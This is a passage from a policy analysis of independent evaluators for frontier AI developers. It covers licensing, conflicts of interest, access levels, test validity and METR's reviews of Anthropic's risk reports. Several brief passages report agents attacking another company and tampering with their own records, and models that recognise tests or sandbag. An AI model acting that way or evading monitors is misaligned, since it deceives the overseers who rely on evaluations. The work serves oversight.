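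### What accreditation can establish

An accrediting office can check the things about an evaluator that don't change quickly. It can confirm that the evaluator's staff have tested frontier models before, look at its accounts for ties to developers, and give it a practice case with known faults to see how many it finds. These checks would exclude impostors and careless firms, which is worth doing in a new industry where almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor.

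Accreditation cannot guarantee that a particular result is correct. TÜV Rheinland was experienced and properly designated, but it still missed a fraud because it looked where the manufacturer expected it to look. Accreditation also cannot make up for missing science. If every laboratory uses the same flawed test for deception, they can all pass inspection but will all miss the same deceptive model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Funding better tests may do more towards that than strict licensing requirements.

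An AI evaluator's accreditation also goes out of date quickly. OSHA recognises a laboratory for five years at a time, which is suitable for testing products like circuit breakers. But an AI evaluator that passed inspection in 2026 with tests built for conversations might be of little use a year later for testing teams of agents. New York's bill would have officials review the accreditation rules every year, and the July FRONTIER text makes obsolete methods a ground for losing a licence. A short licence, perhaps twelve months, renewed only if the evaluator passes a new practical test, would keep evaluators current more gently than revoking the licence of a firm whose methods were good when it applied.

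## Keeping evaluators independent of the companies they examine

Even a competent, licensed evaluator may soften a report to keep a client. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer agrees the fee with its chosen IVO and can replace the IVO later. Serious findings are expensive to fix and can delay a release, so an evaluator that wants the work has a reason to become known as easy to deal with. Even without a bribe, it can run fewer tests, describe a failure as an area for improvement, or leave out a doubt it cannot prove.

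Having so few clients makes the pressure worse. An AI evaluator that loses one of its two clients loses half its income, and only three or four other companies could replace that client, whereas an accounting firm with 500 audit clients can lose one with little effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators already say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

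### Insurers as an alternative to hired evaluators

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that the IVO schemes in Congress and the states share a design flaw, because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A law enacted in Connecticut in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. Their certification would help a company defend itself in court, which may give developers a stronger incentive to look for an evaluator that will grant it.

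The essay instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk charges too little and pays the claims with its own money. An IVO that makes the same mistake keeps its fee, and the July bill's immunity clause protects it from nearly all claims. LawAI adds that insurers sometimes have more reason to reduce risk than the people they insure. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains more from fireproofing than any single owner does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

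Insurers are not ready for this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist, so they cannot price the risk. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to make customers reduce it. Catastrophes are harder still because every policy limits what the insurer pays. If a disaster costs $100 billion and the policy pays the first $2 billion, the insurer bears only 2% of the loss, so it will spend much less on prevention than the public would want.

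Insurers would also need someone to test the models, and would probably hire the same small group of evaluators. That would still be an improvement, because the evaluator's client would be the insurer, which would lose money if the evaluation was too lenient.

Supporters of the competitive market proposed in Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reply that a licensed evaluator cannot be as lenient as its client would like. A Fortune (2026) opinion piece supporting the FRONTIER Act argues that other dangerous industries already rely on independent institutions, citing aircraft, drugs and company accounts. But public agencies approve aircraft and drugs, while listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, the arrangement critics of IVOs object to.

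A Fathom writer's op-ed in the Washington Examiner compares an IVO's work to a crash test. In the United States, a federal agency and an institute funded by insurers run the best-known crash tests, mostly on cars they buy from dealers. The carmaker does not choose the tester or pay for the test, so the comparison supports changing the bill.

The market's supporters argue more convincingly that reputation rewards honesty. A certificate from an evaluator known to approve everything does little to help a developer reassure customers, so honest evaluators should be able to charge more. A study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat found some evidence of this, but an experiment in the same market showed that reputation had not kept most auditors honest.

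### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chose and paid. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its certification. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements it required, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

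Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 of the plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
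- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, where the auditors were not expecting it. This let the researchers compare honesty in the two groups. The table below includes figures for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. A reading "just below the limit" is between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

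| Measure | Plant hires its auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while repeat checks found that 59 per cent did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly for the plants that had not hired them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors.

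About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations.

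Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They estimated a net social benefit of about $6,000 per plant and called the figure far from definitive. Gujarat's regulator extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015.

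### How far the results apply to AI developers

The Gujarat results suggest that licensing alone doesn't keep evaluators honest. Gujarat already had certification, a limit on repeat audits and the threat of losing a licence when 29 per cent of the checked readings falsely showed compliance. The July FRONTIER text relies mainly on licensing and revocation, and doesn't limit how long an IVO can serve the same developer.

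The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. A Gujarat auditor measured the same pollutants with the same equipment as the engineers who checked its work, so a large difference usually meant that the auditor had been careless or dishonest, whereas two honest AI evaluators can easily disagree. Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would also be risky. If accuracy were judged against a second evaluator's result, both would earn most by running the same conventional tests and would have little reason to look for an unusual danger.

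Repeat checks would also catch fewer bad evaluators than they did in Gujarat. Each audit firm in the new system there handled about six to nine plants and took many readings at each, so rechecking 20 per cent soon revealed its reporting habits. An IVO with one client might file only two reports a year. If officials repeated a random fifth of all reports, that IVO would have a 36 per cent chance of facing at least one check in any year (1 − 0.8²), rising to 75 per cent if they repeated half. Companies of this size could afford to have half of the ten or so regular reports a year repeated, but the work would take up a lot of scarce staff.

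Changing evaluators is also more disruptive in AI than in factory audits, because a new evaluator may need months to understand how a developer trains, stores and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex settings. They also note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American experience shows this incentive is not enough without oversight.

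The experiment most clearly supports the narrower conclusion that the same auditor behaves differently when the company it examines cannot hire, pay or dismiss it. This effect is not specific to pollution audits, and client pressure should be stronger on AI evaluators that have only one or two clients.

### Credit rating agencies

The United States has already tried a system in which the government recognises evaluators and the companies under review pay them. The SEC has recognised certain credit rating agencies since 1975, and for decades federal rules required banks and funds to use their ratings when deciding which bonds to hold. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. Issuers could then compare the ratings each agency was likely to give and hire the most generous agency.

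The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that agencies later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006. This does not prove that fees inflated the ratings, because the agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie better isolated the effect of payment by comparing ratings of the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Moody's gave higher ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match.

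Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies. Griffin and Tang found that one rating agency's surveillance team judged complex mortgage products more accurately than its team that dealt with customers. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment from Senator Al Franken that would have ended this choice for complex products such as mortgage securities. A board made up mostly of investors and overseen by the SEC would have assigned an agency to give each product its first rating. Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced the amendment with a weaker provision, which told the SEC to study the conflict and set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff reported in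 December 2012 and recommended a round-table discussion, which took place the following May. The SEC never adopted an assignment system.

Opponents argued that investors would treat an assigned rating as having the government's approval, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. They also asked how a board would judge accuracy when a bond might take years to default. These objections also apply to AI evaluators, and the last is more serious for them because AI catastrophes, unlike bond defaults, are too rare to provide statistics. But the objections mostly support adding repeat checks to random assignment, as Gujarat did. The amendment also failed because the large agencies had a profitable business to defend and Congress had handed the decision to an official body that could keep studying it. AI evaluators have no such business yet, so Congress would find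 it much easier to start with assignment than to introduce it later.

The SEC tried a milder remedy. Since 2010, sellers of such products have had to share with other rating agencies the data they give the agency they hire, so that the others can publish competing ratings. Those other agencies have rarely done so, because nobody pays them for it. Giving several AI evaluators access to a model would probably fail in the same way unless someone also paid for their time.

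### What each safeguard removes

The U.S. House of Representatives' July text sets stricter financial rules for compliance auditors than for IVOs. A developer cannot hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it cannot make the fee depend on the audit's results. The bill's section on IVOs has neither rule and leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to regulations. Those regulations must also require IVOs to report their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. An adequacy assessment leaves far more room for leniency than a compliance audit, so Congress should apply the rules on fees and financial interests to IVOs directly.

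If officials applied the bill's licensing test literally, an organisation that earns all its money from AI developers could hardly count as independent of the industry. The bill sets no figure for how much dependence is acceptable, so officials will have to decide.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group led by Brad Carson, has proposed the most complete set of safeguards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have government staff conduct all examinations at first. Once enough good private evaluators existed, a developer would choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A large difference between their results would prompt a review. Developers would pay for examinations through a fund run by the regulator. Government staff would always decide whether a safety framework was adequate, so private evaluators would only check compliance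 with it.

| Safeguard | Where it appears | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on mutual financial interests | July FRONTIER Act, for compliance auditors; New York's S. 10373 | A gain from the developer's rising value | The wish to be hired again |
| Fee not tied to results | July FRONTIER Act, for compliance auditors | A bonus for a favourable report | The same |
| Disclosure of funding | July FRONTIER Act, for IVOs | Secrecy about who pays | The dependence itself |
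| Pooled funding | ARI's blueprint | The developer's control over payment | Its power to choose, unless the government assigns |
| Cap on income from one developer | ARI's blueprint | Extreme dependence on one client | Pressure from several clients with the same interests |
| Compulsory rotation | ARI's blueprint | A relationship without an end date | The wish to win the next client |
| Assignment by government | ARI's blueprint, for the second evaluator; the EU's scientific panel | The developer's power to choose or dismiss | Pressure from officials; careless work |
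| Yearly review of the market | July FRONTIER Act | Congress's ignorance of the problem | The problem, until Congress acts |

Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Pooling would only partly protect evaluators' independence, because a developer that can still choose its evaluator can replace a strict one, and the pool will then pay the replacement.

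A cap on income from one client is difficult to apply in such a small market. If five developers pay similar fees and an IVO can earn no more than 50 per cent of its income from any one of them, each IVO needs at least two contracts, so this work alone could support only two IVOs. ARI would therefore adjust its cap to the size of the market. A large accounting firm could easily meet any cap, but it might hope to sell the developer it evaluates tax advice or consulting worth more than the evaluation. After the Enron scandal, Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and IVOs would need a similar rule.

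The payment rules don't prevent an evaluator's staff from hoping for a better-paid job at the developer. Many also have past ties to developers. Miles Brundage, for example, did policy research at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A ban on hiring anyone who had worked at a developer would exclude many people who understand frontier models. ARI's proposed limits on moving between evaluators and developers are more practical, particularly if they stop an evaluator's staff from joining a company within a year or two of examining it. Staff who hold shares in a developer should have to sell them. The July bill requires a compliance audit report to list its personnel's conflicts of interest but does not forbid such conflicts.

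In its yearly review, the Government Accountability Office would cover threats to IVOs' independence and recommend changes. It could find, for example, that developers had replaced every IVO that filed a harsh report, but Congress would have to amend the law to stop this.

The Under Secretary's power to order repeat assessments may already allow a limited form of assignment. The July bill lets officials require a repeat assessment from "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one the developer chose, so officials could pick a second IVO at random. However, the bill does not specify who would pay for the repeat assessment, and an IVO hoping to win the developer as a client would still have a reason to be lenient.

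### A hard finding with five developers and four evaluators

The numbers in this example are invented. Five developers each need one evaluator for the next three years and pay $8 million a year, so each contract is worth $24 million. There are four evaluators. One of them has a single client and must decide whether to report that the client's safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate. Its chance of keeping the client for the next three years is 90 per cent if it omits the finding and 40 per cent if it reports it.

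Under client choice, honesty reduces the evaluator's expected income from this client from $21.6 million (0.9 × 24) to $9.6 million (0.4 × 24). The $12 million loss is more than half of what it expected to earn. An evaluator with two such clients would lose the same amount, but this would be only 28 per cent of its expected income.

Under random assignment, a regulator picks one of the four evaluators by lot for each developer. Each evaluator can expect a quarter of the five contracts, worth $30 million, regardless of what it has reported.

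| Arrangement | Expected income lost by reporting the problem |
|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $12 million |
| Developer chooses, central pool pays | $12 million |
| Random assignment, but each developer may exclude one evaluator | $6 million |
| Random assignment with no exclusions | Nothing |

The third row assumes that the developer would exclude the evaluator only after a hard finding. The evaluator then loses its one-in-four chance of a $24 million contract. Legislators might allow exclusions for good reasons, such as a leak of trade secrets, but an official should have to approve each one.

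With separate random draws, each evaluator also has a 24 per cent chance (0.75⁵) of getting none of the five contracts, and three years without this income could force a small organisation to close. The regulator could instead guarantee every evaluator one contract and assign the fifth at random, so an evaluator that one developer had excluded would still have work.

In this example, random assignment removes the penalty for honesty, but it also lets an evaluator run half the tests and still earn the same $30 million. Repeat checks therefore matter as much as random assignment, and poor results in them should reduce an evaluator's chance of future work.

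### METR's investigation of OpenAI

An evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving a fee. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, relies on donations and accepts no compensation for evaluating companies' models, so it would pass most independence tests based on payment.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the investigation's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI paid no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits over the six days, and depended on them to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. TNW points out that OpenAI was the subject of the investigation, its funder and the maker of its main tool.

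OpenAI controlled other things the investigators needed. It set the dates they could examine and agreed seven questions with them, including one it had asked them to add. It decided which records to hand over and raised the limit on how fast they could use its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute. The investigators could not query the unreleased model that was mainly responsible for the attack, although OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

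OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30 snippets, compared with more than 100 in the private version. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR therefore did not have full editorial control. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have since signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators that have it, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

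The arrangement also protected the investigators in some ways. They had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. The published report includes unflattering findings, describing about 700 agents attacking another company and other agents tampering with their own records.

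Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Evaluators rarely admit this, and the admission is better evidence of the conflict of interest than an outsider's suspicion. It also shows that a ban on fees is not enough, because METR could lose access to the next incident even though it had no payment to lose.

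METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that several companies give METR continuing free access for research unrelated to any particular evaluation. Free credits can be worth a lot. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker with a stolen key had used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had granted for free. The theft went on for three weeks, and METR did not notice at the time, partly because its normal work uses so many credits.

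The July bill does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether such credits would count as one. Credits that an evaluator uses up while examining the developer that donated them are more like laboratory supplies than an investment. Continuing free access for other research is more valuable to the evaluator, and the developer can withdraw it after a harsh report.

A central pool could buy the computing that evaluators need, just as the fee in Gujarat had to cover the cost of taking samples. Even at a tenth of the daily rate in the OpenAI investigation, 250 working days would cost about $1.7 million for each developer. Alternatively, the law could require developers to supply the computing and forbid them to reduce it after an unfavourable finding. Under either rule, evaluators would not have to rely on a developer's goodwill for computing. The developer should have no say over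 the wording of the report except to remove genuine secrets, and an official should be able to review each removal.

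## Giving evaluators access and judging what they find

An independent evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer gives it too little access. Even with full access, it has to judge how much its tests prove, because officials may halt a model or leave it in use based on its report.

### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs the version of the model that staff or customers will use and a second version without safeguards, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model's abilities without the released product's filters. Ordinary public accounts are not enough, because they limit how many requests a user can send. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that these limits may leave testers with too few runs for a statistically sound result.

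Internal records show how a model behaves when nobody is watching for a particular fault. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search for intrusions had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, three months before the earliest it had disclosed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing the records for an outsider exposed this gap before METR had examined the missing set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why the company dropped a test.

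Evaluators often get only days to test a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to notice an odd result, design a new test for it and repeat the run. A small computing budget limits evaluators in a similar way, because an agent may work on one task for hours and its work must then be reviewed, usually by another model.

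### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters, then combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an evaluator can conclude | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | The model can do at least what it did in the tests, and certain safeguards fail | Minor updates; models that pose low risk |
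| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal values as well | Substantial | A more precise estimate of ability, from a better-aimed search for weaknesses | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal values, and the means to retrain the model | Comprehensive | Probably the most accurate risk assessment available | Step changes in ability; release decisions that depend on the result |

Log-probabilities, one of the grey-box values, show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer, which always starts with the same distinctive word, in 1 per cent of its replies to a request. A black-box tester who sends the request 50 times has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing that answer (0.99⁵⁰), while a grey-box tester can read the first word's 1 per cent probability from a single reply.

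White-box access lets an evaluator train the model a little further, which can bring back an ability that safety training has suppressed. If a few examples are enough to produce expert work, the model almost certainly had the skill already, but with too many examples the evaluator would be teaching it the skill. The two deeper levels of access overlap because both include some view of the network's internal activity, so a contract or regulation should name the tools an evaluator will get as well as the level.

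Deeper access creates risks for the developer. A skilled outsider can work out parts of a model's design from its log-probabilities, and an evaluator who visits several laboratories may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by giving evaluators expiring accounts and letting them use the tools through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. Some of the more ambitious technical protections are still too slow or awkward for large models.

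### What the law entitles evaluators to see

The EU's Code of Practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, and Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. This matching is their interpretation, and the Code does not specify when each standard applies. If they are right, a developer could argue that black-box access with minimal information is enough even for a much more capable model.

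The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act is stronger. A very large developer must give its IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and any other information the IVO reasonably needs. Compliance auditors get much the same access. A developer can also hand over an unreleased model for evaluation without triggering a public report, because such access does not count as deployment.

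However, the bill doesn't define "timely" or guarantee any computing budget. It is also unclear whether a developer that has no version without safeguards must create one, because a right to see existing systems may not include a right to have a new one built. The Under Secretary could settle these points in the regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, perhaps by requiring AL3 for any model more capable than the last one the IVO examined.

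Developers may impose security conditions on both kinds of evaluator. They can restrict compliance auditors' note-taking and copying, and can require them to read documents on the premises. Conditions on IVOs must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". This is a good limit, but it omits cybersecurity, national security and public safety, which the clause on auditors includes. Developers could still protect model weights, which are trade secrets. But a hazardous laboratory protocol that an outside biologist wrote for a test may not be a trade secret, so Congress should add public safety to the list.

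A pilot at OpenAI shows how strict such conditions can be. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted them on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers still found several vulnerabilities. But staff could be less frank if an escort sat in on their interviews, so the regulations should guarantee private interviews.

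OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Under the July bill, an IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. Without this rule, a reader cannot tell whether an evaluator that reported no problems had looked everywhere or had been denied access.

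The rule would be more useful if a serious limit on access had consequences. As written, an IVO could record that the developer refused access to an internal model and still call the developer's safeguards adequate. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one, and IVOs should have to do the same. Compliance auditors need the basic rule too, because they must describe the information they reviewed but not the information the developer refused to show them.

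### Why a test score is a lower bound

A model may fail a task because it was given a poor prompt or too little time, and better tools might let the same model succeed. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on its ability at the task.

An evaluator can miss a dangerous capability simply because it makes fewer attempts than an attacker would. Suppose a model finds a working cyberattack in 2 per cent of independent attempts. An evaluator that makes 10 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰), while an attacker who makes 100 has an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Even after 30 failures in a row, the evaluator could not rule out a true success rate of about 9 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. Attackers also have more time, and can use tools that did not exist when the evaluator ran its tests.

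A high score can mislead too. The model may have seen the answers in training, or a careless grader may have accepted a plausible protocol that would not work. Even a genuine success shows only that the model can do the test task, which is often easier than the real one. For example, a model that breaks into a practice network may not be able to break into a well-defended power company.

Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has observed this and thinks it may happen more often than researchers realise. A model could deliberately do badly on a test, either on a person's instructions or by its own choice, which researchers call sandbagging. More realistic tests should help. But Anthropic's ways of measuring whether a model recognises a test are imperfect, so an evaluator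 cannot simply correct the score for it.

### What a legal threshold can rest on

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so a law can more safely base a duty on a high score than an exemption on a low one. If a valid test shows that a model can help novices make a pathogen, further testing won't overturn that finding, and a law can reasonably require the developer to add safeguards. But if a low score exempts the developer from adding them, the developer saves money by testing badly.

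An exemption should therefore depend on how hard the evaluator tried. A law could require tests on a version without safeguards, a minimum number of attempts and the best tools available at the time. It could also make the exemption lapse after a few months, or whenever the developer changes the model. A safety margin would also help. If danger begins at a score of 50 and better prompting has typically added 15 points, the legal threshold should be no higher than 35.

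The computing threshold avoids these problems because a model cannot change a count of arithmetic operations by sandbagging. But the count is only a rough proxy for danger, so it is better suited to deciding which models evaluators must test than which are safe.

The July FRONTIER text relies on IVOs to judge whether the safeguards are adequate and does not set a score for them to apply. IVOs can therefore take weak tests and missing evidence into account, but a developer can challenge an unfavourable opinion more easily than a score.

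### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR has made judgements of this kind about Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that the company's models pose little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder forms. It concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly with scale.

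In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to small changes that did not alter the conclusions.

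METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

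A finding that depends on a model lacking some ability goes out of date quickly. The risk report covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic had finished training at least one newer internal model by the time METR published its review on 20 October, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. An evaluator's report should state which missing ability a finding depends on, so that officials know when to stop relying on that finding.

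The case also exposes a weakness in the July FRONTIER standard, which weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. An IVO that agreed with METR could pass a model because the model cannot yet do much harm, despite distrusting the developer's monitoring. The IVO would probably list the monitoring as a weakness, but the favourable verdict would attract more attention.

Reviewers can test a company's argument better when they can ask questions. In March, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted report and other materials for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), and answered more than two dozen questions. In another review, METR (2026) used non-public materials to examine Anthropic's argument, made in a February report, that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

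For an 11-week study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company gave METR much more access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. METR drew on the same access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In November, it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

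The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed on the speed-up. The public version described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. For a related measure, the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, METR's own estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

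Suppose a law required extra safeguards at a factor of two, and a developer's estimate was 1.9 with an interval extending above two. The developer would have to add the safeguards if the law used the upper end of the interval, but not if it used the central estimate. Using the upper end would produce more false alarms. It would also give developers a reason to measure more precisely, because a narrower interval could fall entirely below two.

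The better access did not give the public better evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

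That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. Under the July bill, the IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary, who could check the reasoning without making public how to speed up AI research.

### Models used only inside the company

Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable models while the public had no access to them. A duty to test at release does not cover such models. A model used inside the company may also be able to do more harm, because it can often access source code and computing systems that customers never use.

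An IVO's duties under the July FRONTIER text cover internal use as well as release. But its regular reports can be six months apart, and the developer's staff can start using a model before the IVO assesses it. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three internal models in July, August to September, and September to October. An IVO that reported at the end of June and again at the end of December might not write about any of them until staff had used all three for months.

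The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment when risk changes significantly, but must first learn that the new model exists. The bill's quarterly summaries might reveal it, but a notice before staff gain wide access to a more capable model would be more reliable. The IVO could then decide whether to examine the model early.

California's SB 53 relies much more on the developer. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages risks from internal use and must send the state summaries of its assessments, but the law does not require an outsider to examine the models. The framework may also commit the developer to little. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility.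 That may be fair, but it leaves the state with little to enforce on internal deployment.

The SAFE draft goes furthest, since it would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment. If deployment begins only when staff adopt a model for everyday work, that check could have come too late for the unreleased OpenAI model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, because it was running in an evaluation. To cover such cases, the law would have to treat a large test run with access to real tools as internal deployment, or require evaluators to approve the test environment first.

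Evaluators can also examine a whole company at intervals instead of one model at a time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. In a progress report, METR (2026) called periodic company assessments much more promising for misalignment than checks of a single model at release. METR was describing its own project to its funders, but the July incidents support its view because they arose from test environments and monitoring as much as from any one model.

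### Reports that officials can compare and use

Suppose one developer reports that its model scored 45 per cent on a set of biology questions, and another reports 40 per cent. The first developer gave its model four options for each question, while the second asked the same questions without options. The second model probably knows more, despite its lower score, because a model that knows 27 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 45 per cent on the multiple-choice test (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.25).

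Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports Anthropic's warning that a score can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open, and even on how the options are arranged. OpenAI changed a published biology benchmark from multiple-choice to open questions for its o3 model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite this as an improvement, but one that outsiders can interpret only if the developer documents it well.

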